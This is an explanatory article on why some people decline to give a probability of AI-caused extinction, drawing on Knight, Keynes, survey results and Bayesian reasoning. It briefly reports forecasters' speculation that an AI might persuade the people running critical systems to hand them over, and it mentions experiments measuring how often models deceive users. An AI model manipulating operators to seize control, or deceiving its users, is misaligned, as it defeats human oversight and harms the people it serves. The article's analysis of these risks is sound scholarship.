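# Knightian and Radical Uncertainty as Reasons to Decline an AI Risk Probability

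## Credences, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

A person's p(doom) is the probability, usually stated as a percentage, that they give to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent catastrophe. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in probabilistic reasoning. It became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about AI risk in 2023. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The general press soon picked up the figure, including the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A few days later Shendruk (2026), in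 *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such numbers are not based on data.

Some people decline to give a probability of AI catastrophe because they think the evidence supports no particular number, or that stating one would mislead. They don't necessarily think AI is safe. The Cosmos Institute, for example, holds that AI risk deserves attention but that p(doom) is the wrong tool for thinking about it. The case for declining comes from economics and decision theory, where Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued in 1921 that some uncertainty has no measurable probability. Critics reply, using axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, that anyone who chooses consistently is acting on a probability anyway.

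People have different catastrophes in mind when they discuss AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse (such as building a biological weapon with AI's help), misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and slower harms that arise as AI spreads through the economy and politics. It also distinguishes a catastrophe, which might strike a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, from an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover. P(doom) concerns the existential kind, but, as the surveys below show, people often ask about one kind and quote the answer as if it were about the other.

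### Credences, frequencies and probabilities from a model

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that a meeting will waste their time. The 50% is how confident they feel given the agenda and the people attending, not a frequency calculated from past meetings. A colleague with the same agenda could say 20% without either of them making an arithmetic error.

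A person's credences have to fit together. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this requirement exact by tying belief to betting. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) summarises his account. A person who gives an event the credence *p* must accept any bet on it at that price, and an opponent chooses the stake and the side. The credences are coherent if the opponent cannot choose bets that guarantee the person a loss.

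Suppose someone gives catastrophe a credence of 0.3 and "no catastrophe" a credence of 0.8. An opponent sells them a ticket that pays 1 if catastrophe comes, for 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 if it does not, for 0.8. The buyer spends 1.1 and collects exactly 1 either way, so they are certain to lose 0.1. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so the bets serve only to define the credence.

Cutting the 0.8 to 0.7 removes the loss, but using 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.95 and 0.05, would also remove it. Coherence rules out some combinations of beliefs but still allows a wide range of probabilities.

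A frequency comes from counting. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used the city's parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation, and the next year's records could show that the figure was out of date. The figure describes a population of children, regardless of how Graunt felt about it.

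A model can also give a probability without a count of past outcomes. A fair die has six equally likely faces, so each has a probability of 1/6 before anyone throws it. That figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the die is fair, which a few hundred throws can test.

One person often uses all three kinds together. An insurer's credence that a particular driver will crash this year is based on how often similar drivers crash. A probability is warranted when data, a tested model or a relevant track record backs it, so that other people have reason to accept it. The insurer's credence and the guess about the meeting are both legitimate credences, but only the insurer's is warranted.

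Every p(doom) is a credence. The event has never happened, so it has no observed frequency, and people disagree about whether any model could substitute for one. Some people who give a number acknowledge the difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and in the same answer called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

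### How far the estimates spread

Estimates from well-known people cover nearly the whole scale. The Cosmos Institute lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at roughly 95 to 100%, Hinton at 10 to 20%, and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. But these people volunteered their figures without agreeing on a date or on what counts as doom. Surveys are a fairer test because they use the same wording for everyone.

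Two critics of such estimates, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best-executed exercise of its kind. It ran from June through October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor report in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the chart.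 Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed and asked them to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the "concerned" participants, all experts in the subject, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "skeptical" participants, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, but only 22 people took part and the organisers picked them because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about opinion at large.

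AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a much larger and less select set of people. Its 2023 survey, reported in Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median probability for extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. In the next survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the organisers think their sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on.

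The newest comparable figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that the Forecasting Research Institute polls in waves. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, with separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives 2% by 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In a smaller poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

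| When people answered | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Published 2024 | "Skeptical" group | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Published 2024 | "Concerned" group | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
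| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |

The third column matters as much as the last. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the 2022 tournament had separate questions for extinction and for the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave extinction 0.38% and the wider catastrophe 2.13%, while AI experts gave 3% and 12%. Asking about the wider catastrophe instead of extinction therefore multiplied the estimates by about four to six. That is less than the eightfold gap between the two groups on extinction alone, and much less than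 the gap within the expert group, whose upper quartile was 48 times its lower one. Differences in definition explain some of the spread but cannot explain most of it.

They also get lost when estimates are reported to the public. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, summed up the AI Impacts median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The respondents had answered a broader question, which also covered outcomes where humanity survives but has no power over its own affairs.

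A wide spread of expert estimates leaves an outsider without an expert figure to adopt. It does not prove that every estimate is worthless, since someone in one of the tails may have excellent reasons. Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers, and observes that trusting the experts works when there is a consensus.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight tried to explain why businesses make profits by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. People face a risk when they can measure the odds, which lets them insure against it or build it into their costs, and uncertainty when they cannot. Knight thought the difference so great that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", in a passage that Cuzzolin quotes.

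Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning them particular probabilities. Cuzzolin illustrates this with a gambler who faces ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with a different distribution of results. If the gambler knew all ten distributions, and knew that someone would choose the door by a fair draw, they could average the distributions and would face only ordinary risk. The uncertainty is Knightian when they have no basis for weighting the doors.

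People who cite Knight against p(doom) sometimes leave out part of his scheme, which has three kinds of probability judgement. *A priori* probability is calculated mathematically, as with a die. Statistical probability comes from sorting past cases into classes and counting. Where nobody has a valid basis for sorting cases, people fall back on what he called estimates. He did not think these foolish or impossible, and observed that business people make them all the time and even judge how far to trust them. But he denied that an estimate has the standing of a measured risk. Knight's work therefore supports the claim that a "10%" chance of doom is a different sort of thing from an insurer's 10%, but not the claim that a person cannot form such an estimate.

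In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and held that this relation has a numerical value only in some cases. For example, he thought that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. Cuzzolin opens his timeline of alternatives to ordinary probability with this book, which he credits with the idea of interval probabilities.

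Keynes returned to uncertainty in 1937, in a *Quarterly Journal of Economics* article defending his *General Theory*. Unlike roulette, his examples of uncertain matters included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention will become obsolete. On such matters, he wrote, "we simply do not know". He also observed that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had properly calculated the probabilities, a point that bears directly on those who decline to give a probability for AI risk. Keynes saw no contradiction between acting this way and lacking grounds for a probability, since in his view the action did not supply those grounds.

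The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived this tradition in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They use the term for any uncertainty that people can neither resolve by looking something up nor describe with a known probability distribution. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues take a narrower idea from the book that is more useful for AI. They call uncertainty radical when people cannot even list all the possible outcomes.

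They contrast AI with drug safety. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and mainly needs to learn how often the drug causes it. With the most advanced AI, they argue, many of the possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Knightian uncertainty applies to the second group, where the analyst can describe the event but has no rate for it. Radical uncertainty applies to the third, where the analyst cannot even describe the event.

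### A die, an asteroid, a euro exit and AI extinction

The die is a case of risk, but if a stranger weights it in some unknown way, a gambler faces Knightian uncertainty. The six possible outcomes are the same, but the argument from symmetry no longer holds. A few hundred throws would turn this back into risk. The categories describe what people know about a thing, so they can change even when the thing itself does not.

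No asteroid impact in recorded history has been large enough to end civilisation, but scientists can still give a defensible probability for one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the method in Normal Tech. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to larger ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. An unprecedented event can therefore have a warranted probability. This one counts as risk in Knight's sense because small and large impacts obey the same physics.

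When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so. The possible outcomes were known, since Greece would either leave by a given date or not. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that a Greek exit also belonged to several broader classes of events, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Each class has its own frequency, and nothing about the event determines which one to use. This is a mild form of Knightian uncertainty. The frequencies give some guidance but conflict with one another, so a careful forecaster ends up with a number that others might accept as reasonable without feeling bound to adopt it.

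Estimating the probability of human extinction from AI has the same difficulties as estimating that of a euro exit, and some others. There is no record of small AI takeovers from which to extrapolate to a large one. People have modeled parts of the problem, for example by using estimates of the brain's computation to guess how much a human-level system would need. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these models rest on far shakier assumptions than the asteroid figure does, and that they leave out whether humans would lose control.

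A commenter on their essay added another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, because the asteroid does not depend on us. AI exists only because people build it, and the companies that make it more capable also work to make it controllable, since customers want products that do what they are told. AI risk therefore has no obvious "if nobody does anything" case. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may give 2% and 17% because only one expects governments to step in.

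### Whether "extinct by 2100" is a well-defined event

"AI causes human extinction by 2100" can have a probability even if nobody can list the ways in which AI might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues come close to denying this when they argue that a probability measure needs distinct events that people can describe, and that the set of AI harms does not meet this condition. But the condition applies to the events that are assigned probabilities, and here there can be just two of them. On 1 January 2101 there will be living humans or there will not. These outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so the only formal requirement is that their probabilities sum to 1.

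A registrar can likewise calculate a city's death rate for a year from its population and the number of deaths, without knowing what anyone died of. The rate includes deaths from diseases that no physician has yet named.

What radical uncertainty does damage is one way of arriving at the number. An analyst might add up the routes to extinction, treating them as separate:

P(extinct) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(routes nobody has thought of)

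If the listed routes come to 2%, the total is at least 2%, and the last term could be almost nothing or very large. Unforeseen defences may also make the listed routes less likely than they look. The formula is still true, but it doesn't help us find an upper bound. People who decline to give a probability because of radical uncertainty therefore have a good objection to numbers built up in this way, but this doesn't give them an objection to the question itself.

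Having only two possible outcomes does not make them equally likely. Someone might reason that humanity will either die out or survive, and so give each a probability of a half. By the same reasoning, if they divided the future into extinction, disempowerment and everything else, they would have to give each a third. The probability of extinction would depend on how they divided the possibilities rather than on evidence. Keynes criticised this style of argument in 1921.

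The definition of p(doom) is somewhat vague, but most of the vagueness is manageable. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at fewer than 5,000 surviving humans, which a forecaster can work with. The phrase "caused by AI" is harder to apply. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial threats in their own right. Two people could agree on every detail of a future war or pandemic and still disagree about whether it counts toward p(doom). A written rule about attribution would narrow that disagreement a good deal.

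"Permanent loss of humanity's potential" is a much harder case. Grey and Segerie define existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime. To decide whether such a loss has occurred, a person would need to know what humanity could otherwise have achieved and that it will never recover, and would need a view on which achievements matter. People living under a tyranny in 2100 could not tell whether it was permanent.

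The organisers of the 2024 adversarial collaboration tried to define the idea precisely. Besides extinction, they counted an "unrecoverable collapse", beginning before 2100, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. This makes the loss measurable, but nobody could settle the question for a million years. The definition also excludes a prosperous dictatorship, which Grey and Segerie would count, because it would have plenty of people and output.

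The usual wording of p(doom) covers extinction or something comparably permanent. Extinction is a reasonably clear event, but the second category is vague, so someone who declines to give a probability can fairly object that part of the question has no clear meaning. The objection is weaker when the question is about extinction by a stated date, because the problem there is a lack of evidence.

### Three refusals

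The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance between 60% and 80%, while others thought it low and the evidence for it very weak. A further group answered that far too little is known to make an estimate. That last answer could mean any of three things, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

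Declining to give a probability could mean that the person has no credence, so that no amount of questioning would elicit one. Keynes is the classic proponent of this view, with his examples of rain clouds and the price of copper. Among people writing about AI, Carpenter and colleagues come nearest to it. They hold that when nobody can list the outcomes, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". But they also propose that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then attach probabilities to them, which would be a strange plan if probabilities were impossible to give. Outright denials that anyone has a credence about AI catastrophe are rarer than the frequent appeals to Knight suggest, and Knight himself would not have agreed with them, since he expected people to form estimates.

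Someone who declines to give a probability may instead accept that people have credences about AI but deny that any of them is warranted. Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest case. They write in Normal Tech that they largely agree with the defence of probabilities for one-off events, but they object on empirical grounds that forecasts of AI extinction are extremely unreliable and lack justification, so governments should not base policy on them. They accept that this could change in principle, though they do not expect it to. A tested model of AI catastrophe would answer their objection, but not that of someone who claimed to have no credence at all. The Cosmos Institute makes a similar but stricter objection. It accepts that a p(doom) of 50% and one of 95% are both coherent, but argues that no observation could show either to be wrong.

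The remaining possibility is that a person holds a credence but thinks it should not be published. This differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about warrant, because they explicitly say they are not asking forecasters to stop publishing. They want forecasters to show how they reached their numbers, and policymakers to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

People who state this third position are hard to find, since those who withhold a number seldom announce it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky's essay on when AI might match human abilities, comes closest to a principled statement of it. He declined to name years or turn his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the stated figures would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also worried that voicing his feelings about the date might harm other people's mental health, and he granted that his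 conduct seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. The essay concerns when the technology will arrive, not the risk of catastrophe, about which he has spoken openly.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describes a less principled version. According to the International Business Times, he says that AI executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they are withholding a belief to protect their reputations. Whatever their motives, the objection to publishing is about what happens when other people hear the number, and better evidence about AI would not remove that objection.

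## The argument that no AI extinction probability is warranted

Narayanan and Kapoor open their 2024 essay with an invented forecast, in which the two of them predict an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence before taking the figure seriously, and they think people should ask the same about a p(doom). Their argument in Normal Tech comes down to five premises:

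1. A forecaster can give a sceptic a reason to accept a probability in only three ways: by counting similar past cases (induction), by calculating from a model that both of them accept (deduction), or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment (subjective estimation).
2. No set of past cases resembles AI extinction closely enough to give it a frequency.
3. Nobody has a tested model from which to calculate its probability.
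4. Judgment that rests on neither past cases nor a model is a guess.
5. Governments should not impose costly restrictions on people because of a guess.

The last premise is political, and it limits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to government policy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies who benefit from open models. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation, because listeners can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasts of AI extinction, and they think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

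A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. Someone worried about AI could respond that a company building a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Both sides would then owe the public a justification, and the lack of a warranted number would not favour either.

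### Counting similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases considered similar enough to an event that their frequency can be used to estimate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing the class always takes judgment, even for a car insurer, but they say the choice matters more for some events than for others. It hardly matters for a coin toss. For car accidents, different data sets might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters considerably more for political events such as a Greek exit from the euro, and they think it matters far more still for AI extinction.

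People have proposed several reference classes for extinction from AI, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate an extinction probability. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, discusses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and the decline follows a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everybody gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this figure seriously.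 The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it over a further ten-millionfold range. If the plotted line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. The line's slope also changed considerably during the 50 years. A similar calculation for AI would have far fewer deaths to work with, and those deaths would involve today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

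Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus when she wrote *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends forecasting such events anyway. She points out that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class, and cites James Acton's view that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today is about as hard as predicting an American presidential election from only the elections held before 1804. Acton still thinks it is worth trying, partly because forecasters have to ask useful questions, such as how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds of nuclear use.

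Her main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably would not attack, while Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast was 45% on 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

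This shows that a group of forecasters can make useful forecasts of a one-off event even when press reports conflict. But one success, chosen by an employee of the platform, is weak evidence for the method, and the invasion was easier to forecast than AI extinction. Countries had invaded their neighbours many times, and Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014. As the troops gathered, people with different theories of Russian politics could also agree that an invasion was becoming more likely.

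Hickman's argument about priorities is better. Governments have to divide money among asteroids, climate change and AI, and she thinks a collection of speculative arguments about a large risk may help them more than a solid estimate of a tiny risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still question whether assigning a 10% probability to the speculation adds anything useful.

### Reference classes for personal credences

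People who give a p(doom) can reply that they don't need a reference class because they are stating a degree of belief rather than a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects this reply, telling defenders of every interpretation of probability that "the reference class problem is your problem too" (quoted by the Cosmos Institute).

Suppose that 3% of drivers in a town crash each year, as do 8% of drivers under 25 and 1% of drivers who have passed an advanced test. To form a credence that a particular 23-year-old from the town who has passed the test will crash this year, someone has to decide how much weight to give each frequency. They still have to decide this if they treat the credence as a personal belief, and de Finetti's betting rules don't settle it, because credences of 1%, 3% and 8% are all coherent.

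The Cosmos Institute argues that the probability of human extinction from AI depends on how the forecaster describes the event, which someone might call a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. The first description suggests a very low probability, since no technology has yet wiped out humanity. The last suggests no definite probability, unless the forecaster counts species that more intelligent species drove to extinction, in which case the probability looks high.

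Hájek's argument applies to insurance as well, so it cannot by itself show that a p(doom) is worse than an insurer's estimate. The two differ in how much they change when a reasonable person describes the event another way. Insurers can tolerate the change in their estimates, but an estimate of AI extinction may change from a negligible risk to a likely disaster.

Even without a reference class, we can sometimes put an upper limit on a probability. In an example from titotal, nobody has a data set of world leaders who died by slipping on a banana peel, but we can be confident that a given leader won't die that way next year because we know roughly how people die. With AI, people disagree about the background facts that would set the limit, such as whether a very capable system would stay under human control.

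### Calculating from a model

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes works out that a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and says that his chance of catching the man on a stakeout is exactly two-thirds. He has no record of similar thefts, but he can be precise because he knows everything about the thief's plan except which bust holds the jewel.

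Astronomers can similarly estimate the probability of an asteroid impact, but only for the case where nobody tries to stop it. titotal points out that they have no reliable way to estimate how likely people would be to deflect a very large asteroid.

Any model may also be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says that a risk estimate has to allow for errors in the estimate itself, and that for unlikely disasters this allowance often matters more than anything else. Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 1%, the possibility of error adds one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's own figure. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that following Bostrom's advice produces a guess, since no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong.

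Taken strictly, this would rule out the asteroid estimate too. Astronomers also have to guess how likely their model is to be wrong, but they can check many parts of it against observed impacts, which gives them reason to set that probability low. Nobody can check a model of AI takeover in this way.

Forecasters often try to get around the lack of a model by splitting the question into steps. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jhrosenberg and another forecaster accept that nuclear war comes close to Knight's definition of uncertainty, but argue that breaking the problem into pieces moves them "closer to risk". This works when there is data on the pieces, or when experts can agree about them.

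Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also give a badly wrong answer if it ignores how the stages are related. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. If getting through the first stage had raised Trump's chance at each of the other five to 80%, the answer would have been about 16%. Estimates of AI extinction risk made this way have the same weakness, because a world that fails to notice a dangerous system may also be bad at stopping one.

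### Judgment without cases or a model

Without past cases or a model, a forecaster has only their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that relying on judgment merely spares forecasters from explaining themselves. Participants in the 2022 tournament speculated that an AI might persuade the people running critical systems to hand them over, that it might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they found no special knowledge or evidence in the participants' explanations that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can forecast something so rare.

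The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. This shows that a person can sincerely give a number that depends mostly on the question, although the respondents were members of the public and the surveys didn't measure how much the wording would change an expert's estimate.

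Still, "guess" may be too harsh a word for some of these judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people often cannot explain their intuitive reasoning, and an engineer may notice a real problem with a bridge before being able to say what it is. But a warranted probability has to give other people a reason to accept it, and outsiders cannot tell the informed hunches from the others, so none of them are warranted.

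Hickman replies that people who avoid numbers make forecasts anyway, in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and she asks what that word means. She cites a 1999 study of intelligence analysis in which 23 NATO officers gave widely differing interpretations of common phrases for likelihood. If one person means one in a million and another means 2%, stating the figures would show them that they disagree. This is a good reason to state a credence clearly, but it doesn't make the credence warranted, since someone can express a baseless belief precisely.

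### Numbers that the world can correct

The Cosmos Institute instead judges whether a probability is useful by whether observations can correct it. John Graunt's figure for child mortality passes this test, as do estimates of how deadly a disease is. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had thought that Covid-19 killed 10% of those infected rather than 1%, hospital data would soon have corrected the estimate. But a forecaster with a p(doom) of 5% can switch from one story about how AI kills everyone to another and raise the figure to 7.5% without any observation contradicting the change.

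The essay distinguishes proximate estimates from ultimate ones. For Covid-19, the proximate estimates included the hospitalisation rate, and the ultimate one was the proportion of infected people who died. Epidemiologists had models connecting the two and could test them against actual deaths. AI researchers can also make proximate estimates, such as how often a model deceives its users in an experiment or how often a safety technique fails, but they have no tested model for deriving a probability of extinction from them.

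It is more reasonable to demand that evidence short of the catastrophe could change the estimate, and that people who disagree could say beforehand which way it would change, than to demand that an observation refute each individual probability. Asteroid estimates meet the first demand. The second is too strict, because a forecast of a 30% chance of rain may have been excellent even if the day stays dry, and we judge weather forecasters over hundreds of days.

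### Evidence that fits both views

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The essay accepts Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a credence and revise it as evidence comes in, but argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could not settle on a canonical probability of AI extinction, or p(doom).

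The rule for revising a credence is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. We should have expected roughly what we saw over the past few years, improving systems and no catastrophe, whether or not AI will cause extinction. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the evidence barely changes the odds. For the same reason, our survival so far is little reassurance, because most people who fear extinction expect it only from much more capable systems.

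Suppose one person starts with a 1% credence in AI extinction and another with 90%. They agree on the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, and the pieces are independent.

| Starting credence | After ten items, each with a ratio of 1.05 | After two items, each with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 94% | 99.9% |

The first person starts with odds of 1 to 99. Ten weak items, each multiplying the odds by 1.05, raise the probability only from 1% to about 1.6%. Reaching 50% would take 95 such items. Two strong items, each multiplying the odds by 10, are enough to reach 50%, and a third would raise the probability to about 91%. So the number of news stories about AI matters much less than whether those stories were far more probable under one rival view than another.

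If the evidence is weak, the starting credences determine the final ones. The essay compares a worldview to a programming language. In an ideal form of Bayesian reasoning, a theory gets a higher starting credence if it can be stated in a shorter program, but a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. The author contrasts Yudkowsky's view that AI pursuing the wrong goals leads to disaster by default with Bostrom's comparison of building AI to risky surgery on patients who will otherwise die. Different futures look simple in each framework. Averaging over many moderate theories may not help, because a change of language can raise or lower the starting credences of whole groups of theories together.

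The author denies that this lets people choose any number they like. The difference between two frameworks is limited by the length of the translation between them, measured in bits, and each bit can change the odds by a factor of two. But this limit is very loose. The odds at 90% are 891 times the odds at 1%, so a translation of just under ten bits would be enough to produce that disagreement, and a single typed character usually takes up eight bits.

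People with rival views can also read the same evidence in opposite directions. The essay's example is an AI system that finds a large number of zero-day exploits, ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. Someone with the first framework may conclude that AI is becoming powerful faster than people can control it. Someone with the second may see a warning that will push governments to act in time. If the person at 90% gives this evidence a ratio of 2 and the person at 1% gives it a ratio of one half, they move further apart, to about 95% and 0.5%.

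The essay also restates the difficulty with "permanent" losses in terms of computation. A program that simulates the future has to stop at some point, and humanity might recover after that, so any such program will misclassify some futures.

### Whether ordinary evidence already favours one view

A reader of the essay objected that strong evidence is common. If astronomers on a planet that no large meteor has ever struck saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them, they could use ordinary physics and geology to work out what would happen. The reader thinks we can likewise learn a great deal about AI from what we already know about algorithms, economics and international politics. The reader says that people who argue about AI extinction appeal to such facts all the time, and that a sufficiently patient reasoner should be able to settle the matter.

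The author answered that the astronomers agree about how meteors work, whereas disagreements about AI concern the mechanism itself. If a theory on which AI is deadly and a theory on which institutions keep it safe both predict today's world perfectly, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and no amount of computing power would supply evidence to favor one over the other.

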